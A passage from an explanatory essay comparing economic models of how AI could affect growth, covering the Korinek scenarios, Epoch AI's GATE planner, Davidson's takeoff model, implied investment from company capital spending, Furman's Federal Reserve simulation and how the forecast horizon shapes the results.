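The argument about returns to scale is that doubling the number of people and tools would double output even without new ideas, but more people also have more ideas, so output more than doubles. For most of history, the extra output fed more people, who then produced still more output and ideas. This feedback loop no longer operates in rich countries, because families have fewer children as they get richer. AI would restore it, since a richer economy could build more AI workers.

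Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation. They conclude that none of these decisively rules out explosive growth, and that AI able to replace people across the economy could plausibly cause it. This doesn't show that the objections are wrong.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this review and Davidson's earlier report useful as thought experiments but limited in method. The economist Matt Clancy, debating Besiroglu in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, argues that the further economists take a model from the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely it is that one of its previously harmless simplifications will start to matter. Besiroglu replies that growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial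 Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones.

The catch-up cases show that factories, roads and cities can expand at that pace. But those countries could copy technology and buy machines that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. Clancy's warning also applies to the cautious models, since an elasticity estimated from past jobs may not hold for AI.

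### One conventional model, three scenarios

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published at the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 are the best test of what a conventional model does with strong assumptions. Their model divides each task into single performances, such as reviewing one contract. AI can help a person with a performance or carry it out alone. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ about 62% of workers. Workers in these occupations who lose their jobs have to search for new ones.

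All three scenarios start in mid-2026. The team estimates that AI then affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for 10% of that work, or 1.4% of all work.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
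| Part of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The direct gain in TFP follows Hulten's multiplication, as in Acemoglu's estimate. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income, the share of tasks affected, the share of use and the gain (measured in logarithms) give

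0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. GDP rises by more because automation makes capital more useful, so the economy builds more of it. In the extreme scenario TFP is 13% higher than without AI, while the capital stock is 56% larger. The extra capital accounts for more than half of the rise in GDP, even though rising unemployment holds output back. This is a partial version of the AK mechanism, with machines taking over the work that people used to do.

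The extreme scenario is unusually easy to compare with GATE because both involve a similar amount of automation. In GATE's default run, according to Potlogea and Ho, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work and growth is about 15% a year. These rates are fairly close, even though the models have different authors, treat computing power differently and use slightly different elasticities. Part of the remaining gap arises because AI slightly more than doubles productivity on the tasks it does in the extreme scenario, whereas in GATE it can do practically unlimited amounts of the easiest work.

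Both growth rates depend on how fast AI's share of all work rises. In the extreme scenario, that share has to rise from 1.4% to 30%, about 21-fold, in three and a half years. In the modest scenario, it has to rise only about threefold. Korinek and colleagues assumed these endpoints, so the 15% growth rate shows that standard theory allows such growth but does not measure how likely it is.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, then ran the model on the answers. In the median result, GDP is 8.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, and it grows 5.3% a year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median member of the public predicted growth of 2.5%. The surveys differ in other ways, but people seem to expect more of AI when they think about tasks than about the economy.

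Several omissions probably make the results too low. The model has no advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It leaves out further improvement in machines that already did some of the work before 2024, although Jones and Tonetti found that such improvement accounts for most of the past gains from automation. In the model, AI research also has no effect on how quickly AI improves.

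Other omissions could make the results too high. The model has no business cycles, financial crises or catastrophic accidents. It also leaves out the possibility that workers who lose their income will spend less, which would put others out of work. It assumes that displaced workers who find a job in another occupation immediately earn the normal wage there, however little experience they have. Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would be without AI, because pay outside cognitive work is 34% higher and offsets the losses of cognitive workers. But with 12% unemployment, spending might still fall.

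Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that outside reviewers disagreed about the scenarios. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Must five conditions all hold?

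In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) write that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single digits, and that a slightly extended Solow model can produce explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers. They also expect AI's abilities to keep increasing rapidly, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and have bet money against growth of 15% or more through 2033. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

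They recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year is twice as rich after 15 years. At 16.6%, it is ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. This check is useful because a forecaster who predicts 15% growth should be able to say what people would buy with ten times the income. It doesn't show that such growth is impossible, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from economies that grew slowly.

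Moll and Imas list five conditions that all have to hold for growth to reach double digits. The conditions are not equally demanding.

**Fast automation across the whole economy** seems the hardest condition to meet, because even 15% growth took a 21-fold rise in AI's share of work in the extreme scenario. But automation doesn't have to cover everything. In the earlier example where AI does everything except physical work, effective labour can at least triple, which is enough for more than eleven years of 10% growth if capital keeps up. Epoch AI likewise argues that partial automation could cause a short surge in growth if it happened in under ten years.

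**Rapid growth depends on continued high spending on what AI produces.** A sector adds to GDP growth in proportion to its share of spending. If automated industries grow by 50% a year and make up 20% of spending, they contribute 10 percentage points. If falling prices reduce their share to 5%, they contribute only 2.5. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects, as Coey does, that people will want some services because a person provides them, and will spend more of their money on those services. He compares this shift with the movement of 40% of American workers off farms and into factories and offices.

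The best reply is that such shifts take time. Farming took generations to shrink, and during a rapid expansion the automated industries could contribute a lot to growth before their share of spending fell. New products and investment could also keep that share up, because firms building more machines buy automated output regardless of what households want.

Moll and Imas include scarce physical inputs in the same condition. The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, argues that the world doesn't have enough resources to make today's economy 30 times bigger in its present form. Suppose that in the AK model, land and minerals are in fixed supply with a weight of 0.1 in production, and capital initially grows by 30% a year. Output growth begins at 27% and is still about 20% after the capital stock has grown tenfold. With a weight of 0.3, the highest that GATE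 allows, output growth falls from 21% to 9% over the same expansion. Scarce resources would thus slow growth gradually, and would do so sooner if the economy were less able to do without them.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas traces an old worry back to writers such as Martin Ford, who argued that an economy must decline if automation takes away the incomes of the people who buy its products. The usual reply is that all output is income for someone. If workers earn less, the owners of machines earn more, and they can spend or invest the extra income. In the AK model, a higher saving rate even makes growth faster.

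That reply assumes that savings always turn into investment. A firm that expects no customers may not build a factory, however much its owners have saved. Governments could support spending with transfers. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI. Neither their model nor GATE includes a shortage of demand, so we can't use either to estimate how likely one is.

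**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** In the AK model, losing capital to attacks has the same effect as faster depreciation. If attacks destroyed an extra 5% of the capital stock every year, growth of 30% would fall to 25%. Growth would fall below 10% only if attacks destroyed more than 20% a year. Smaller incidents could still do a lot of harm if they led firms or governments to stop using AI for long periods. But the condition is too strict as a general requirement, because a rapidly growing economy could suffer considerable damage and still grow by more than 10%.

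Economic growth can exceed 10% without automated research causing explosive technology growth, if machine workers are cheap enough. In the extreme scenario, economic growth reaches 15% even though faster research has raised the general stock of ideas by only 0.6%. But something has to make AI that cheap and capable, and Korinek and colleagues say their assumptions about AI's gains already include any benefit from AI improving itself. Automated research may therefore be necessary for fast growth in practice, even where a model doesn't require it.

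The conclusion depends heavily on the number of conditions. If each independently had a 60% chance of holding, the probability of all five holding would be 8%, compared with 22% for only the first three. The conditions also aren't independent, since AI good enough to automate most work quickly would probably be good at research too. Moll and Imas make a strong case that fast growth needs more than capable AI, but a list of requirements can make an outcome look less likely than it is when some of them overlap or aren't strictly necessary.

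### Why automated research gives such different results

The predictions of models of AI and research range from almost no effect to infinite growth. Korinek worked on two models near opposite ends of that range, so the difference doesn't come from rival schools of economics.

In the Anthropic Institute's model, the economy spends a set share of GDP on research, starting at 3.5%. AI raises this budget only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, the research budget in 2030 is 32% larger than it would be without AI. If it stayed 32% larger permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be only about 10% higher, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. That increase would take decades. By 2030, the stock of ideas is growing by only 2.0% a year instead of 1.7%. Korinek and colleagues call the effect a likely lower bound because research in their model never leads to better AI.

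*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds that missing link by modeling several research sectors, such as software, hardware and the rest of the economy, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI does more research, which produces better AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

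A simplified calculation shows how the loops combine. Suppose that AI can do a share f of the tasks in both production and research, that the elasticity of substitution is one, and that capital grows by 1%. Using values from Korinek and colleagues, output rises by

0.4 + 0.6f + 0.32f percent

The 0.4 comes from ordinary capital, the 0.6f from automated work in production, and the 0.32f from the extra ideas that automated research eventually produces. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1%, which happens when AI can do more than about 65% of tasks. Below that, the extra output isn't enough to add another 1% of capital, and the loop dies out.

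Davidson and colleagues get a much lower threshold of 13%, because research in their model also improves chips and algorithms. As a result, 1% more capital produces considerably more than 1% more AI work. Automating hardware research has the largest effect, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other fields. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

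Just above the threshold, growth may still take many decades to accelerate. The 13% and six-year figures both assume an elasticity of one, which rules out bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, growth explodes only if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly.

GATE is between these two models. In GATE, research improves AI hardware and software, as it does in the model by Davidson and colleagues. But AI never discovers better ways to farm or build, and it doesn't directly replace the researchers.

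| Model | What research improves | How AI speeds up research | Elasticity of substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | AI hardware and software | Higher output pays for more of it | About 0.6 | Cheaper digital workers, no general TFP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues | Everything people do, but not AI | Higher output pays for more of it | 0.5 | Ideas 0.6% higher by 2030 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI hardware, software and other technology | AI also does research tasks | 1 in the main calculation | Singularity within six years in one simulation |
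| Jones and Tonetti | The productivity of machines and people | Machines take over research tasks | Well below 1 | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 |

Unlike most of GATE's simplifications, leaving out general TFP growth lowers its results. The omission matters least in the first years, when cheaper digital workers have a far larger effect than TFP growth would.

The strength of the technological loop depends on how quickly research gets harder, which differs between fields in GATE's default values. If AI did all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubled the research effort, the extra effort would raise the growth rate of software efficiency by 10%, but the greater difficulty would lower it by 20%, so progress would slow down. For hardware, the difficulty would lower the growth rate by only 5%, and progress would speed up slightly. With these values, an explosion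 driven by software research alone would die out, but one that included hardware could continue.

Hardware research would also be harder for AI to speed up than software research. A programmer can test a new algorithm within hours, but a new chip design may have to wait two years for a factory. The feedback loop with the strongest returns is therefore also the slowest, which makes a singularity within six years hard to reconcile with the time it takes to build things.

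## Who decides how much the model economy invests in AI?

Every feedback loop in these models requires investment. Research makes digital workers cheaper, but the economy gets more of them only if it spends part of its output on chips and research instead of consuming it. Davidson wrote his own rules for how fast this spending would rise. Epoch AI's model has an imagined planner choose the best amount, and most economists who model markets assume firms invest as long as they expect a good enough return.

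### Davidson's spending rules

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. His Full Takeoff Model, set out in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute, with AI taking over a growing share of the tasks.

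The model moves forward in short steps. Each step starts with the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

This determines which tasks AI can do. AI then raises output and speeds up research, so the next step starts with better algorithms, better chips and more money. Some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold.

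Investment follows rules that Davidson set by hand. Companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and from then on they spend more:

| What grows | Growth after the wake-up |
|---|---|
| Hardware research | 17% a year, up from about 4% |
| Software research | 25% a year, up from about 20% |
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles about every three years |
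| Largest training run's share of the world's AI chips | Triples every year until it reaches a cap |

These are informed guesses. For chip spending, Davidson looked at recent semiconductor sales, how long it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries at war have expanded munitions production. For hardware research, his comparisons included American defence and space research after the Second World War.

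Spending also rises with GDP. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four points faster. With Davidson's best-guess settings, the step from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about twelve years if AI doesn't help with research or production, and about five if it does. (Runs with random inputs give a median of about three.)

The rules depend on what AI can do and on the size of the economy, but not on profit. If chips became ten times as expensive, or AI companies earned nothing, spending on chips would still double every three years. Davidson says he did not model in detail whether the money would come from AI companies' revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations.

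Davidson's rule for chips, doubling every three years, means growth of 26% a year. Actual spending has grown much faster. The finance researchers Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It rose by 69% in 2025, and forecasts imply that it will almost double in 2026. These totals include warehouses and offices, but AI is probably behind most of the increase. Davidson's historical comparisons were therefore too cautious, at least for the first few years. The 6% threshold is harder to check, because nobody measures how many tasks AI could readily automate.

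### GATE's planner

Epoch AI replaced such rules with a choice. The social planner in GATE looks for the path of saving and investment that gives a representative household the most welfare, where welfare is the total over all future time of

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, t is the number of years from now and n is population growth. β (beta) is the discount rate, which measures impatience, and η (eta) is relative risk aversion. *GATE* gives defaults of 0.25% for population growth, 5% for the discount rate and 1.45 for risk aversion.

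The first part of the formula gives less weight to the future. With the default values, welfare ten years from now counts for 62% as much as welfare today, and welfare thirty years from now counts for 24%. The second part makes each extra dollar worth less to people who already consume more. If someone's consumption doubles, their next dollar is worth 63% less. A tenfold rise in consumption provides roughly 65% of the welfare gain that infinite consumption would, so even a planner who expects enormous wealth doesn't sacrifice everything to reach it sooner.

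At each moment the planner can use output in five ways:

- consumption
- computing hardware
- hardware research
- software research
- other capital, such as factories and offices

Together these cannot cost more than the world produces. In the default run, the planner also has perfect foresight, so it knows exactly how much computing power it will take to automate each task.

### How a taste can halve growth

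The welfare formula leads to a simple rule for saving:

growth of consumption per person = (return on investment − discount rate) ÷ risk aversion

Suppose investment returns 30% a year and the discount rate is 2%. Putting off a dollar of consumption for a year then yields 28% after allowing for impatience. People in the model save more until they expect to be so much richer next year that an extra dollar will be worth 28% less to them. Risk aversion determines how much less the next dollar is worth for each 1% rise in consumption. If risk aversion is 1, the dollar is worth 1% less, so consumption has to grow by 28% a year. If it is 2, the dollar is worth 2% less, and growth of 14% is enough.

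The technology is the same in both cases. In a fully automated AK economy, output grows at the same rate as consumption in the long run, so a difference in preferences halves economic growth. The table shows the share of output such an economy would save if each dollar of capital produced 35 cents a year and 5% of capital wore out annually, which gives the 30% return.

| Who decides | Discount rate | Risk aversion | Share of output saved | Growth a year |
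|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed saving rate | – | – | 25% | 4% |
| Planner | 2% | 1 | 94% | 28% |
| Planner | 2% | 2 | 54% | 14% |
| Planner with GATE's defaults | 5% | 1.45 | 64% | 17% |
| Planner with GATE's highest risk aversion | 5% | 6 | 26% | 4% |

The world now saves about 27% of its output. If people kept saving at roughly that rate, the model economy would grow by about 4% a year, but with GATE's default preferences it grows by 17%. Full automation and cheap machines make fast growth possible, and the planner takes advantage of this by saving a far larger share of output than people do today.

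GATE's range for risk aversion, from 1 to 6, therefore covers both ordinary and explosive growth in this example. The default value comes from studies of how households respond to ordinary interest rates, and nobody has observed how they respond to a lasting return of 30%.

### Why economists use a planner, and where it fails

Growth theorists use a planner as a shortcut for describing markets. Suppose firms compete and households can borrow and lend at a market interest rate. Firms invest until the return on their last project equals the interest rate. Households follow the saving rule above, with the interest rate in place of the return. The economy therefore saves and invests the same amount the planner would have chosen.

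The planner's solution matches the market's only if markets are complete and there are no externalities. Markets are complete when people can trade in or insure against every possible future outcome. Externalities are effects on other people that a decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for. Golub similarly writes in his review for Epoch AI that, with sufficiently complete markets, the two solutions are the same except for the externalities of research. Using a planner also meant that Epoch AI didn't have to guess how AI companies will compete.

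The equivalence fails for research because rivals soon copy a company's discoveries, such as a cheaper way to train AI. The company considers only its own profit, so it does less research than a planner who counts the benefit to everyone. *GATE* acknowledges that this difference could bias the model's results substantially upwards.

Epoch AI's remedy is an optional "R&D wedge", which divides the research budget by a number between 2 and 20 (8 by default) when the planner estimates what research will achieve. The default lowers the expected effect by only about a quarter, because returns to research diminish steeply in GATE.

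The wedge also applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full value of buying chips. This probably helps explain why Potlogea and Ho found that a wedge of 10 barely changes investment in the first year.

The option also treats hardware and software research alike, although rivals may find it easier to copy an algorithm than a chip factory. The planner never revises its original plan, even when research turns out to be more productive than expected.

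It also assumes that companies do too little research. Golub doubts that this is obvious, because AI research can have harmful side effects, such as new weapons and political instability, which companies also ignore. In a market where the winner takes most of the profit, companies may also overspend now in the hope of a monopoly later. He suggests adding taxes and subsidies on investment to GATE, which would be easy and would show how much such distortions change the path of growth.

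GATE has no firms, prices, wages or interest rates. A dominant AI company might hold back a new system to protect its profits, or release it early to beat a rival, but the model can't represent either decision. The lack of prices also makes the model harder to test, because its results can't be compared directly with actual share prices and interest rates, which reflect what investors expect.

### Is the world investing too little in AI?

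In GATE's default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The spending totals that Wachter and Wachter collected for the five American companies are far lower:

| Year | Capital spending of the five companies | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
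| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The planner's $25 trillion is 66 times what these companies spent in 2025 and 23 times the estimate for 2027. The comparison isn't exact, since GATE's figure covers the whole world and includes research. But even if actual AI investment in 2025 was twice the companies' total, the planner's figure would still be more than 30 times as large.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) puts American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Some of this spending would have happened without the AI boom, but the amount above the 2015–2022 trend is 1.3% of GDP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4% for AI investment in early 2026.

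Even if GATE's planner spent all $25 trillion on chips, the model's steep adjustment costs mean that it would at first get only about four times as many as it gets for the $200 billion a year with which the model starts.

The planner accepts such terms because full automation is worth so much in the model. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. If full automation were ten years away, getting $50 trillion a year ten months sooner would be worth about $25 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. Because workers already receive that income, this is a poor measure of the benefit to society, which is the extra output.

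Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and contrast it with the common claim that AI spending is a bubble. They add that this conclusion must be weighed against the harm AI might do. They also tried to explain the gap between actual investment and the model's best level. The research wedge made little difference, so they also turned on the option that makes investors unsure how far automation can go. The best level of investment then fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still around $16 trillion.

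They suggest several other explanations, including fear of future regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and people's tendency to expect the future to resemble the past. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They do not know which explanation matters most.

An error in the model seems the most likely main explanation. GATE's option for uncertainty covers only uncertainty about where automation might stop. Until automation reaches that point, the planner knows exactly how much computing power the next task will take. Yet GATE's range for the training compute needed for full automation spans eight orders of magnitude. An investor who doesn't know whether full automation will take thousands of times more or less compute than expected has good reason to spend less now and wait for evidence.

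The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise a related objection in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell considers the link between computing power and automated jobs the essential question, and he finds little justification for the curve GATE uses to describe it. Both put the chance that the world economy grows 23% in 2027, as the model predicts by default, at roughly one in a thousand. Fradkin doubts that anyone could expand housing, finish clinical trials and resolve the political disputes that quickly. If the gains from automation arrive much later than GATE assumes, the best amount to invest in AI today is much smaller.

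The representative household is another weakness. If investment in AI took up 24% of world output and other investment stayed the same, people would have to cut their consumption by about a third. A planner can make that choice for one average household, but billions of real households would have to make it separately, and many are too poor to cut back at all.

Later spending gives Epoch AI's argument some support. The five companies are on course to spend more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2024, so they seem to have decided that their earlier spending was too low. But this is weak evidence for investment dozens of times larger. Companies could have made enormous private profits by closing a gap that size, and spillovers from research don't explain why they didn't.

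### What companies' spending implies about productivity

Models with markets replace the planner with firms seeking profit and investors seeking a return. Some simplify one side of the market. Korinek and colleagues, for example, fix in advance how strongly the supply of capital responds to its return. Wachter and Wachter model the firms' side in more detail. They start with actual investment and calculate how much better the technology must be to justify it, whereas GATE starts with assumptions about technology and calculates the best investment.

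Their economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. A firm in the AI sector keeps investing until one more dollar of capital just covers its costs:

α × (z ÷ K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The left side is the extra yearly output from that dollar, where z is productivity, K is capital and α (alpha) is capital's share of income, set at one-third. On the right, r is the return that investors require and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Wachter and Wachter set r at 15% and δ at 25% for AI, so each dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year, compared with 12 cents in the rest of the economy.

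If productivity rises 2.7-fold, capital also has to rise 2.7-fold for the two sides to stay equal. The growth of capital therefore shows how much productivity growth firms expect, whatever the required return is, as long as that return doesn't change.

The calculation starts in 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. Assuming that this just replaced the 25% of capital that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion if the forecasts are right. A 2.7-fold increase in capital accounts for that total:

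| Purpose of the spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing a year's wear on the original capital | $155 billion |
| Expanding capital from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion | $1,050 billion |
| Replacing three years' wear on the larger stock | $1,250 billion |

The AI sector was about 3% of the economy before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. This is about five times Acemoglu's main estimate of the ten-year effect on GDP, and is between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues.

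Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. If both happen, GDP in 2030 is 58 points higher and AI makes up 39% of the economy. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating it from spending. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, therefore treats the 5-point case as the most useful for decisions and the larger ones as unlikely extremes.

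The newsletter also stresses that the beliefs needed to justify companies' spending may be false. Wachter and Wachter agree, and compare the build-out with the late 1990s, when telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Companies may also be overspending in a race that only some of them can win, a possibility Golub raised about research. To check how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranged from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle, so each company still seems to expect a large gain. But if some of them fail, the economy will end up with less working capital and a smaller rise in GDP.

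About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion consists of forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027, and no company has given formal guidance for 2027. The result doesn't depend heavily on 2027, since the implied rise in productivity would still be 2.4-fold if spending that year only matched 2026. Other errors would make the true expectation higher, because companies with market power invest less than competitive ones for the same rise in productivity, and cautious managers may also invest less.

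### What interest rates add

We can also use interest rates to compare people's expectations with the models. With GATE's default preferences, people who expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year need a return of about 8% to keep saving at the rate the planner would choose. If they expect 17% growth, they need a return of 30%, because they have little reason to save when they expect to be much richer. A market economy on GATE's path would therefore have interest rates far above those on 30-year US government bonds, which paid about 2.7% above inflation in May 2026.

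That suggests bond investors do not expect anything like GATE's growth, but interest rates are a weaker guide to expected growth when people are uncertain about it. In the model by Wachter and Wachter, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a point because people are unsure whether the next boom will come and save more as a precaution. Because of the same uncertainty, investors demand about 3 points of extra return for holding shares. Windfall Trust contrasts this with work by Chow and colleagues, who expect AI to have a large effect on interest rates.

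The 7% figure is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter derive it from share prices, as the dividend growth needed to justify a dividend yield of about 1% when investors require a return of about 8%. The dividend yield leaves out share buybacks, which also return money to shareholders, so total payouts may not need to grow that fast.

### The build-out in the Federal Reserve's model

Furman asks how much AI investment itself has changed the American economy so far. He uses FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

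Furman feeds the extra spending on AI into his model as a shock starting in mid-2024. People in the model form their expectations from past patterns in the data, and nobody decides to build data centres because of what AI might do. He also leaves out any productivity gain from AI, although he thinks a small one is starting to appear.

By the third quarter of 2026, the build-out alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%, much less than the extra spending of 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes 75% of the extra equipment and construction comes from abroad, and imports don't count towards American GDP. The remaining 25% is worth about 0.3% of GDP.

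The rise in share prices has had about as large an effect as the build-out, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Because the economy was already near full employment, in the model the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which offsets part of the gain by discouraging house-building and other investment.

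| Data-centre spending above trend | Effect on GDP by the end of 2028, without the stock boom |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% |
| Grows by a further 0.5% of GDP each year | +0.7% |

If the AI build-out stopped and AI shares lost their gains, the effects in the model would be roughly the same in reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession.

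Furman's results don't contradict GATE's, because he measures demand from building data centres and leaves out what the data centres will produce. His 0.3% would therefore be a poor guide to AI's long-run effect even if the simulation were exactly right. It also applies only to the United States, whereas GATE covers the whole world, so its output includes the chips that America imports.

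## Does the length of the forecast explain the disagreement?

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on productivity look five or ten years ahead, while GATE's planner has an infinite time horizon. If AI's largest effects arrive late, both sides could be right about the periods they study.

### How far ahead each side looks

| Forecast or model | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Mid-2026 to 2030 | Growth of 2.4% to 15.4% a year by the end |
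| IMF | Five years | 0.2 extra points a year |
| Acemoglu; OECD | Ten years | 0.07 to 0.6 extra points a year |
| CBO | Ten years, with a separate thirty-year outlook to 2056 | Growth of 1.8% a year in the first ten years |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | To 2075 | Productivity 3.7% higher in total |
| GATE | No end date | Growth of about 30% a year by 2035 |

A longer forecast doesn't necessarily predict a larger effect. In Arnon's forecast, AI raises productivity by only about another 2% in the forty years after 2035. He decides in advance which tasks AI can help with, so its effect on productivity has little room to grow once firms have adopted it.

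GATE reaches 30% growth by 2035, roughly when the ten-year estimates end. Its unlimited horizon mainly affects how much the planner invests today. With GATE's default preferences, most of the welfare the planner counts comes after the first ten years, so a planner who ignored everything after 2035 would have much less reason to pay for chips and research now.

### What can change over decades

Over a few years, a forecaster can treat things such as the number of factories and workers' occupations as nearly fixed, because firms need time to build and displaced workers need time to find other occupations. Korinek and colleagues explain that part of the gain from AI therefore goes to the owners of existing capital in the short run. In the long run, firms can build more machines, so in standard models the return on capital falls back to normal and wages rise instead. That result assumes that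 some tasks still require people.

Ideas also accumulate slowly, which is why faster research adds little by 2030 in the model by Korinek and colleagues. In that model, new ideas make workers, but not machines, more productive. Korinek and colleagues say that letting ideas improve machines too would make little difference by 2030 but more over longer periods. Leaving out that effect could therefore cause large errors in a forty-year forecast.

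The same applies to leaving out robots, which is much safer in a four-year forecast than in a thirty-year one. This omission is their main reason for stopping at 2030. Even within those four years, almost all of the difference between their three scenarios appears after 2027.

The price of machine work may be the most important thing that changes. In the earlier textbook example, an economy run entirely on $600,000 machines, which cost about as much as the people they replace, would shrink by 2% a year. If the price fell by 10% a year, after twenty years the economy would be growing by about 7% a year. With a 15% annual fall in price it would be growing by 21%, and with a 20% fall by 55%. Slightly different estimates of this year's price trend can therefore lead to very different forecasts for 2050.

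### How growth rates add up

Compounding also makes a disagreement about growth look larger in longer forecasts. The table shows an economy's size, as a multiple of its starting size, at four constant growth rates.

| Growth a year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4.7% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 16.6% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
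| 30% | 3.7 | 14 | 51 | 2,600 |

After five years, an economy growing by 30% a year is about three times as large as one growing by 2.5%. After fifteen years it is 35 times as large, and after thirty it is more than 1,200 times as large. The growth rates differ by 27.5 percentage points throughout, so when forecasts cover different lengths of time, it is fairer to compare their growth rates than the sizes of the economies they predict.

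Output levels are better than growth rates for judging whether a forecast makes sense. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) points out that few economic studies of AI address what the higher productivity will be for, although growth depends on meeting people's needs and wants. This objection is stronger when growth is fast. An economy growing 4% a year would take a century to become 50 times as large, giving people generations to invent new things worth buying, while one growing 30% a year would give them only fifteen years.

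### What experts expect by 2030 and 2050

Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his co-authors asked people for forecasts over two periods, so readers can see how much the length of the forecast matters. Their survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average and explained their reasoning in writing.

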